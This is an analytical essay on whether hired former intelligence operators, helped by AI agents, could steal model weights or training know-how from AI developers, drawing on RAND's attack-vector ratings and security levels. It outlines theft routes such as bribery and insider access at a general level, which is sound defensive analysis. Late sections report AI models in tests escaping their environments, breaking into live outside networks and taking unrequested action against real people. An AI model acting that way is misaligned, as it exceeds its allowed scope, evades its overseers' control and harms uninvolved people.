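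But ransomware gangs have an easier task than most clients would set. They look for badly defended victims who are likely to pay, and if one is too difficult they can try another. Smeets compared untargeted hacking to smashing the window of any parked car on a dark street to take a handbag. A targeted operation is more like taking the bag from one particular car at two in the afternoon, while someone is driving it. A client who wants a specific rival's designs needs a targeted operation.

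The lack of legal cover also makes it hard for a private client to grow to OC4's size. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee independently has a 2% chance each year of reporting the operation to the authorities. The chance of at least one report within a year is about 33% with 20 employees and 87% with 100. In practice, the decisions wouldn't be independent, because people who work together influence each other. A state can survive exposure, as Britain did when Belgian investigators traced the attack on Belgacom. A private client may face a police raid, so it has good reason to keep its team small.

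Some clients could narrow the gap. A client that owned a telecom company would have some communications data, though using it for cyber operations would usually be illegal. Other clients could seek a government's protection. DarkMatter worked for the Emirati government, and NSO needed Israel's permission to export. A client that makes such a deal gets closer to OC4, but its sponsor will probably want a say in the targets.

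## How exposed are AI developers to a team of hired veterans?

Suppose a client hires twenty veterans, which gives it a capability somewhere between OC3 and OC4, and sends them after a company that builds advanced AI models. The team could try to copy a finished model or to learn how the company makes its models. A finished model is much easier for the company to guard than its methods are.

### Two things worth stealing

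A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

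The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees can use the model without being able to copy it. A developer can therefore keep the files on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count methods for training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it efficiently among them. Employees keep these insights in code, documents, messages and their own memories. The insights range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Experts told the researchers that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which most current language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

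If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits traffic out of its secure storage to one megabyte per second, a thief who could use the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy them. At the same speed, a 20-kilobyte note describing a training method would take a fiftieth of a second, and an employee could describe the method in conversation without using the network at all. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would interfere with legitimate work.

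Better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a client whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing as the developer to get the same result. One stolen insight would probably close only part of that gap, and the client would still need chips, data and engineers to use it. A client without those resources may sell the insight to someone who has them.

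A client that wants to use an advanced model will therefore prefer the weights, and one that wants to build its own will prefer the insights. Stolen weights also lose their advantage as other models catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a state that can get a good Chinese model lawfully would usually gain a year or less by stealing an American one.

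### How RAND rated 38 ways to steal weights

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies. It listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. These include running unauthorised code, misusing login details, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Most of the vectors had already been used in real attacks on other targets. RAND also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and some that several experts vouched for but for which there was no public evidence.

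The experts then estimated how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed using each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them. The final scores roughly represent the centre of the experts' opinions and are not averages.

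Counting the scores in RAND's table gives a picture of how much each level adds:

| Level | Vectors with a score of 4 or 5 (over 60%) | Vectors with a score of 1 (20% or less) |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 28 |
| OC2 | 2 | 23 |
| OC3 | 13 | 9 |
| OC4 | 18 | 1 |
| OC5 | 29 | 0 |

A client that rises from OC3 to OC4 gains five attack vectors with a better than 60% chance of success, and rising from OC4 to OC5 would add eleven more. Two of the five, access to large numbers of zero-days and the interception of communications, stay with the agency when veterans resign. A hired team has a better chance with the other three, which include finding less secure copies of sensitive data, because they depend more on skill and persistence.

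An attack counts as a success in these scores if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. The assumed target is an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores probably exaggerate the danger to a much better protected developer. OC3 also includes disgruntled employees and criminal gangs, and each score describes whichever of these attackers is best at that attack. A team of outsiders may therefore find some of the thirteen vectors much harder than an employee would. The scores also date from 2024, before AI models could do much of an attacker's work.

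A score describes a single attempt, but a team may be able to make several. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 66%. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the developer, which makes the next one harder.

### The eight vectors below OC4's reach

RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach below OC4, but its table has nine that score 1 at all three lower levels. Eight of the nine score higher at OC4, and the ninth, a military takeover, scores higher only at OC5. RAND does not sort the vectors by what they require, so the last column below is an inference.

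| Vector | OC4 score | OC5 score | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate weaknesses in a security product | 2 | 2 | State influence over the people who design or make it |
| Rebuilding a model from its answers | 2 | 3 | Skill in machine learning |
| Reading signals that equipment gives off by accident | 2 | 3 | Skill, special equipment and a place nearby |
| Getting past physical access controls | 3 | 5 | Skill in physical operations, and protection if caught |
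| Defeating the protections built into hardware | 2 | 3 | Skill and a laboratory |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 | Force, and a state to shelter the people who use it |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 3 | 5 | A qualified recruit and patience |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 3 | 5 | State power, or enough money to gain influence |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 | An army |

Only two of the eight, the deliberate weaknesses and the armed break-in, clearly require a state. A client could in principle buy the skill and equipment to rebuild a model, read stray signals or defeat hardware protections, but these three score only 2 even at OC4, and few former network operators have done such work. Getting past physical access controls and placing a candidate require specialists that a team of hackers lacks.

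A wealthy client might have more leverage over an AI developer than its position on the scale suggests. A sovereign wealth fund or a rich individual can buy a stake in a company without hiring hackers. RAND recommends that companies facing OC4 attackers vet their investors, which implies that an investor could be a threat.

But the client may not need any of the eight. Bribery and extortion already score 4 at OC3, so a team that can't place its own candidate can try to bribe or extort an existing employee. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so protection against the most exotic attacks does little for a company that is still open to ordinary ones.

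### Why know-how is easier to steal

In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for algorithmic insights. Ten experts met in San Francisco and another ten contributed separately. Their study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, most of them taken from the study of weights. Six are new, including watching a researcher's screen, drawing insights out of someone in conversation, and the risk from former employees.

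Participants rated threats through people as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5, but for attacks on model weights, bribery and extortion had scored only 1 at the two lowest levels. The experts thought an amateur could also exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in shared software. These attacks need little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's carelessness.

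The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. For insights, each expert answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean only that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually work. The scores also differ partly because the studies count different things as success. An overheard remark may be a complete insight, but it is at most a first step towards stealing several terabytes of weights.

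Even so, a client that wants know-how probably doesn't need a top-tier capability. It may not even need veterans, since their skill adds least where an amateur could succeed. A veteran can still help by working out which researcher knows the answer, keeping the operation quiet and collecting fragments over many months. But she is unlikely to recognise a valuable training method, so the team also needs someone who understands AI research, just as the team spying on the energy ministry needed analysts who understood gas prices.

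A client that can hire such a person could also try to hire directly from the developer. Much of AI research probably spreads through personal contact, as the know-how behind Collins's laser did. Unlike a stolen document, a researcher who joins the client can explain a method, adapt it to different chips and say which experiments failed. She may still owe her old employer secrecy, but hiring her is legal in itself and carries far less risk than breaking into a network.

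Some competitors copy a developer's capabilities through its ordinary service by distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the three American agencies, six AI firms based in China used large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND had scored distillation only 2 at OC3 and OC4 in its 2024 table, but warned that this type of attack could change quickly. The six firms already had AI engineers and computing. A client without either would gain little from copying answers, and hiring former intelligence staff would not provide them.

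### What the five security levels require

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the corresponding OC level. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; reviews by outsiders |
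| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Restricted software for working with the weights; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for storing weights; eight layers |

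The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others called unnecessary or impractical. A company's level is therefore a useful summary of its precautions, but it doesn't guarantee what would happen in an attack.

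In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technologies were enough to build an SL5 facility for running trained models. The facility would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but still calls for detailed designs and prototypes. The facility would not protect a model during training, and a company could hardly serve millions of customers from it.

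Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate set of five levels for insights, based mainly on compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only the part of the research she needs. At the second level this is an informal habit. By the fourth, companies restrict foreign travel, require staff to report certain relationships and use encryption to separate projects. At the fifth, they forbid remote work on protected insights and may provide living quarters on site. A company may choose a different level for each asset, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. An attacker who finds the weights well guarded might then go after the insights instead.

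### Where the leading developers stand

Two developers' public promises in 2025 fell well short of SL4. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that Google DeepMind's safety policy planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy named no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo also led RAND's study of model weights and was arguing for a large government programme, so he had reason to stress the gap. The companies may also do more than they promise, and either policy may have changed since.

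The latest evidence comes from security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. All three articles are accounts of the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

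Twenty veterans working for a mid-tier state would be closer to OC3 than to OC4 against a developer in California, because the state's legal powers don't extend there. A developer that fully met SL3 would probably stop them, at least if they had no inside help, but one that fell just short might have the kind of gap an experienced operator looks for. A leading state would be a much greater danger in either case.

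Anthropic also appears to consider its security insufficient for its next generation of models. In his November essay, quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that the company wanted better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) for those models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says no incident or credible suspicion of one caused the delay.

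*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. Amodei wants governments to enforce something similar by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security also improve, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

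Delaying can lose a company ground to competitors, so the delay is better evidence of concern than a promise would be. But it doesn't show what security level the company will reach. RAND expected some measures at the highest levels to take years because they require changes to data centres and hardware. Six weeks may be enough to finish work already under way or close known gaps, but not to go from SL3 to SL5.

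Outsiders can't tell which measures the reviewers found missing, and a company that lacks one important control may be in more danger than one that lacks several minor ones. The reported ratings cover only two developers and measure how well they protect weights, so they are weak evidence of how well either company guards its insights. No hired team like the one in Abu Dhabi is known to have attacked a leading AI developer, though an attack may have gone unnoticed.

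### Veterans as defenders

AI developers can hire veterans too. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team with "concrete experience with APTs", or advanced persistent threats, the skilled and usually state-backed attackers who may stay in a network for years. SL4 calls for more such experience, the ability to find zero-days, and testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. RAND does not say where companies should find these people. Former intelligence staff are an obvious source, though investigators at commercial security firms may also qualify. Developers don't publish how many former intelligence staff they employ, so it is hard to tell how common such hiring is.

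Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a developer that wants to hire veterans itself. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Ortutay, which is 81 times the largest budget in RAND's definition of an OC5 operation. Veterans can also work for a developer legally, so it can hire a hundred of them openly.

Much of what an operator knows is useful in defence. She knows which small mistakes attackers look for, and Joyce drew on the same kind of knowledge in his public talk. She can test her employer's network by trying to break in with permission, and may notice a faint sign of an intrusion that a less experienced colleague would dismiss.

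However, like a veteran who works for an attacker, she no longer has her agency's intercepted traffic or stock of exploits. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them, because commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced state techniques. Former agency staff at a developer would have much the same trouble reproducing them. He also proposes faster security clearances for key employees, so that the government can tell them about current threats. Without those briefings, a defender's knowledge of foreign services becomes more out of date every year.

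Defenders also have more to cover. Suppose that a developer has ten independent ways in, that it blocks an attack on each 95% of the time, and that the attackers try all ten. It will stop the whole campaign about 60% of the time. If its new veterans raise five of the defences to 99%, the figure rises to about 74%. That is a real improvement, but the attackers can still use the five routes that the veterans know less about, which might include bribery or a careless supplier. (The numbers are invented, and real attacks are rarely independent.)

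A veteran needs authority as well as skill. Under RAND's SL4, the security team must be able to refuse compromises on security that other parts of the company want. A former operator who finds that too many researchers can access the model weights will achieve little if managers overrule her whenever a release date is near.

A veteran hired by an AI developer could also become an insider threat, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant. Developers need to restrict and monitor veterans' access as they do everyone else's, ideally by requiring a second person for the most sensitive work.

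Experienced defenders could probably offset the threat to model weights from twenty hired attackers if the developer also meets SL3 in full. The defenders would help much less against a leading state, which still has the access and resources that both teams of veterans left behind.

For insights, veterans may contribute more as organisers than as hackers. Intelligence agencies have long experience of dividing secrets into compartments. Most of the experts with an intelligence background whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered advanced physical protections essential against states, while some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost. Both groups accepted that strict rules slow research, because scientists often need to combine ideas from several projects. If the rules become too onerous, some researchers may leave for a competitor, taking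 what they remember with them.

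## Do AI models make veterans less necessary?

A client who can afford twenty veterans can also rent AI models that find flaws, write exploits and move through networks. Some of these models now do in hours what takes a skilled person days, so the client may need fewer veterans or need them for different work.

### Finding flaws

By mid-November, the bodies that number software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with AI's help. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June and issued 1,415 in October.

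Attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that finders credited to AI tools, attackers had used 14. Other counts show more growth in exploitation. Hinton reports that the US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while publications rose 105%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two thirds higher.

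These figures are weak evidence of how much AI helps spies. Researchers who publish a flaw have usually told the manufacturer, so the 100,000 mostly reflect defenders' use of AI. An agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret adds nothing to the count until someone else discovers the flaw. For a client, it matters more whether a model can find a usable flaw without an expert's guidance.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a test in which OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra a target, the target's source code and standard research tools. The model could run up to 64 subagents, which are further instances that worked on parts of the problem. Human experts supervised safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from suggesting ideas. The model found several zero-days in a browser and wrote working exploits. It did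 most of an exploit developer's work, although people chose the target and confirmed the findings.

AI models can't yet do this work for every product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its success rate on easy tasks was 63%, up from 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but on medium tasks the rate rose only from 15% to 30%. A client who needs to break into a particular gateway may still want a developer in case the model fails.

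Someone also has to sort good results from bad. The most common reason VulnCheck's staff reject a supposed exploit published on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code, according to Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026). AI-written fakes are common for the best-known flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its flaw-finding programme, but only 126 had become published entries when Infosecurity Magazine ran *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Checking and fixing take time, so most of the others may well be real.

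A model can do much of this sorting itself by running each exploit against a copy of the product. Exploit developers learn the same way, which is partly why their skill moves so easily between employers. This may also make them the first veterans AI replaces.

Many attackers may not need new flaws. Google's researchers told Greig that hackers may find looking for zero-days harder than using AI to compare a product before and after a fix and then attacking owners who haven't installed the fix.

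### Work inside networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has planted weaknesses and no defenders. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

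On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder network with no planted way in. Both models in the title broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test, which used the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The models started on a connected machine without a login, and their only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator. They devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

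GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest of its 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). DarkMatter paid some analysts $200,000 a year, or about $100 an hour, so the median run costs less than two hours of a veteran's time at that rate. Both runs fit within the money and time that RAND allows for an OC1 operation, the level of a lone amateur. RAND wrote its definitions in 2024, when a small budget still implied a weak attack.

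But the test left out much of what makes an operator valuable. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models only had to get one password. The operator in the gas operation, by contrast, has to work out which of a dozen officials has the right document, and then stay unnoticed until the negotiations end.

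AISI also tried models on a test copy of its own research platform. It reports that one model found a five-step attack route for less than £150. The institute's engineers and security staff ran this exercise, so it shows what experts can do with models more than what models can do alone.

### Real operations and accidents

State-linked groups have used AI agents against real targets since 2025. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI had conducted almost entirely. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen writes that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

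Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cyber services, so it has a reason to present the change as dramatic. Even by its account, experienced people may have chosen the targets and made the critical decisions, and a veteran may contribute most in those few decisions. The cases don't show that a novice could have run the same campaigns.

Models given hacking tasks have also broken into real systems that nobody meant them to attack. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One case in July was more sophisticated. Booz Allen says that in this case, which it calls the Hugging Face incident, a model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another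 organisation's live network.

AISI also had an incident after it gave agents the internet access a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, limited internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened.

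The accidents are strong evidence that models can break into real systems without a skilled person guiding them. They are also evidence that the models lack operational discipline. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the company's models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An agency would probably remove an operator who did that. A client who uses such agents against a foreign ministry risks attacking the wrong network, or being exposed when a veteran would have prevented it by stopping early.

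### Two predictions

The substitution prediction is that AI gives novices the capabilities veterans used to sell, so clients will need fewer veterans. The complementarity prediction is that veterans gain the most from AI, because they know what to ask a large number of agents to do and when to stop them.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help novices and hackers-for-hire, which would let AI substitute for some of a veteran's experience. In its latest annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing what they want. That would help experienced groups at least as much as new ones.

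Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI currently favours attackers. Martin reports that he began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that "all offensive problems are technical problems". The maxim fairly describes getting through the ministry's gateway. If it were true of espionage as a whole, AI would eventually replace veterans. But a targeting officer who picks the wrong department, or an analyst who mistakes one official's suggestion for the ministry's real price, has made an error that isn't technical.

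### Do novices or experts gain more?

Two studies compare how much AI helps people at different skill levels. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

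The second is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges that the training company Hack The Box ran. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that directed AI agents. The figures by skill level come from IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) and from TechIntelPro.

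| Study | Effect of AI on less skilled people | Effect of AI on more skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| RAND trial, easiest chain completed | 18 percentage points more often | 5 percentage points more often |
| RAND trial, speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| NeuroGrid, output or speed | Sometimes 12.5% slower | Up to 4.1 times as much from elite teams |

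The two studies suggest opposite answers, but neither is conclusive. RAND's differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. NeuroGrid's teams chose whether to use agents, so the teams that used them may already have been more skilled. Hack The Box also sells training to people who want to work with AI, and in its announcement it advises executives to use AI to amplify people rather than replace them.

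The studies also tested different kinds of help. RAND's participants consulted a chatbot, and novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, where the model could teach them basics that the technical participants already knew. NeuroGrid's teams had to manage agents, and weaker teams let theirs run in unproductive loops. Novices may therefore gain more from a model that explains the basics, while experts may gain more from agents they can direct.

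A later RAND study suggests that novices may soon not need to learn hacking themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain requests that drew on no real knowledge of hacking. A person had to step in only when a process froze. This is the best evidence that models can substitute for skilled people, because nearly everyone in the trial had failed the same tasks a few months earlier. But the researchers gave the instructions themselves, so they did not test whether novices would do as well, and the targets had no defenders.

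The episode also shows how quickly such trials go out of date. Aguirre and colleagues published their results in May 2026, and the new results appeared in June. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and they describe shared task libraries and versioned test systems as possible remedies.

A rich client can also replace some skill by paying for a model to work longer on an attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing a model could use on an attack improved its results by about the same amount, with no sign of a limit. The person in charge needed no technical skill to get this improvement.

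The case that AI models can replace veterans is clearly stronger for tasks where a computer can check the result, such as producing a working exploit or obtaining an administrator's password. It is more plausible that models complement veterans where success means going unnoticed, or where the client doesn't yet know what to look for. No published study has tested experts and novices using the latest models against live defenders, and AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models would help a human attacker.

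### What twenty veterans could do with agents

If complementarity holds, AI eases the labour shortage that keeps a hired team below OC4. If agents made each of the twenty veterans 4.1 times as productive, as in NeuroGrid's best case, the team would supply 82 of the 100 or so person-years that an OC4 operation needs. That figure is optimistic because it extrapolates from a three-day competition to a year of espionage. Agents also can't recruit sources or get into buildings, as some members of an OC4 team do. But they can probably translate documents, sort stolen files and maintain software, which a new service often lacks the staff to do.

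A private client with a smaller staff is also less likely to be exposed. If each employee has a 2% yearly chance of reporting the operation, the chance that anyone reports it within a year is 87% with 100 employees and about 10% with five. Replacing eighty people with AI agents therefore removes eighty possible witnesses, though a company that hosts the model may notice what its customer is doing.

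Skilled people can also improve the software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen first ranked models without such software, and adding some changed the order, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A veteran who writes good supporting software could give her employer an advantage, though it may not last if the software is cheap and others can copy it.

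Some of a veteran's knowledge may be hard to get from any model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that fighters come home from wars with tacit knowledge of how to use weapons under real conditions and evade countermeasures, which openly available AI can't supply. Its example is drones. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train. The attacks increased before those reports, so the example is weak support for the argument even when applied to drones. Cyber operators may be easier to imitate than fighters, because everything they do in a network leaves data that a developer could use for training if it had access.

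AI could also make veterans scarcer. According to TechIntelPro, the NeuroGrid analysis warns that if organisations hand mid-level work to AI, fewer people will get the experience they need to become senior experts. The US military already lacks masters. If its journeymen get less practice, people who can still judge an AI agent's work will become more valuable to anyone who wants to hire them.

### Who can use the strongest models

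Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes between models whose developers control access, models whose developers have only limited control, and models that have spread freely. Clients face very different conditions in each case.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cyber work, only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and are approved (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards. AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with their safeguards switched off, so a paying customer could not expect the same results.

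Safeguards may slow attackers more than they stop them. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The trial used 2025 models, whose developers have since had time to tighten the safeguards. A client who uses such a model also has to trust its developer not to monitor what they do with it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid both problems. In 2025 they trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and by July 2026 AISI had measured a smaller gap. If one matched GPT-6.2 Astra within ten months of the Zero Energy results, a client could run it privately by October 2027. But AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

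Until then, a mid-tier state's options are unattractive. It can use a weaker model, try to get around the safeguards on a stronger one, or steal the weights, which requires the kind of team it wanted to avoid hiring. It probably can't build its own model. The NCSC expected in 2025 that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Veterans are therefore probably worth most to such a state in the months before a good enough model becomes freely available.

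### What AI does not supply

A model can search intercepted traffic much faster than a person can, but someone must first intercept it. An AI agent without GCHQ's store of traffic could still try to deceive every Belgacom engineer it could name. Each attempt would cost almost nothing, but it would also give an engineer another chance to report it. Cheap labour therefore makes up for some missing access when targets are careless, but much less when they are alert.

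A model also gives its user no legal protection. Lohn notes that only states can claim that their hacking is legitimate. The police can still seek the arrest of a private client who uses an AI agent to hack someone else's network.

Human sources need a state even more. A model could write the first message to a mechanic at a nuclear site, and perhaps keep up a friendly correspondence for months, but it could not protect him or his family.
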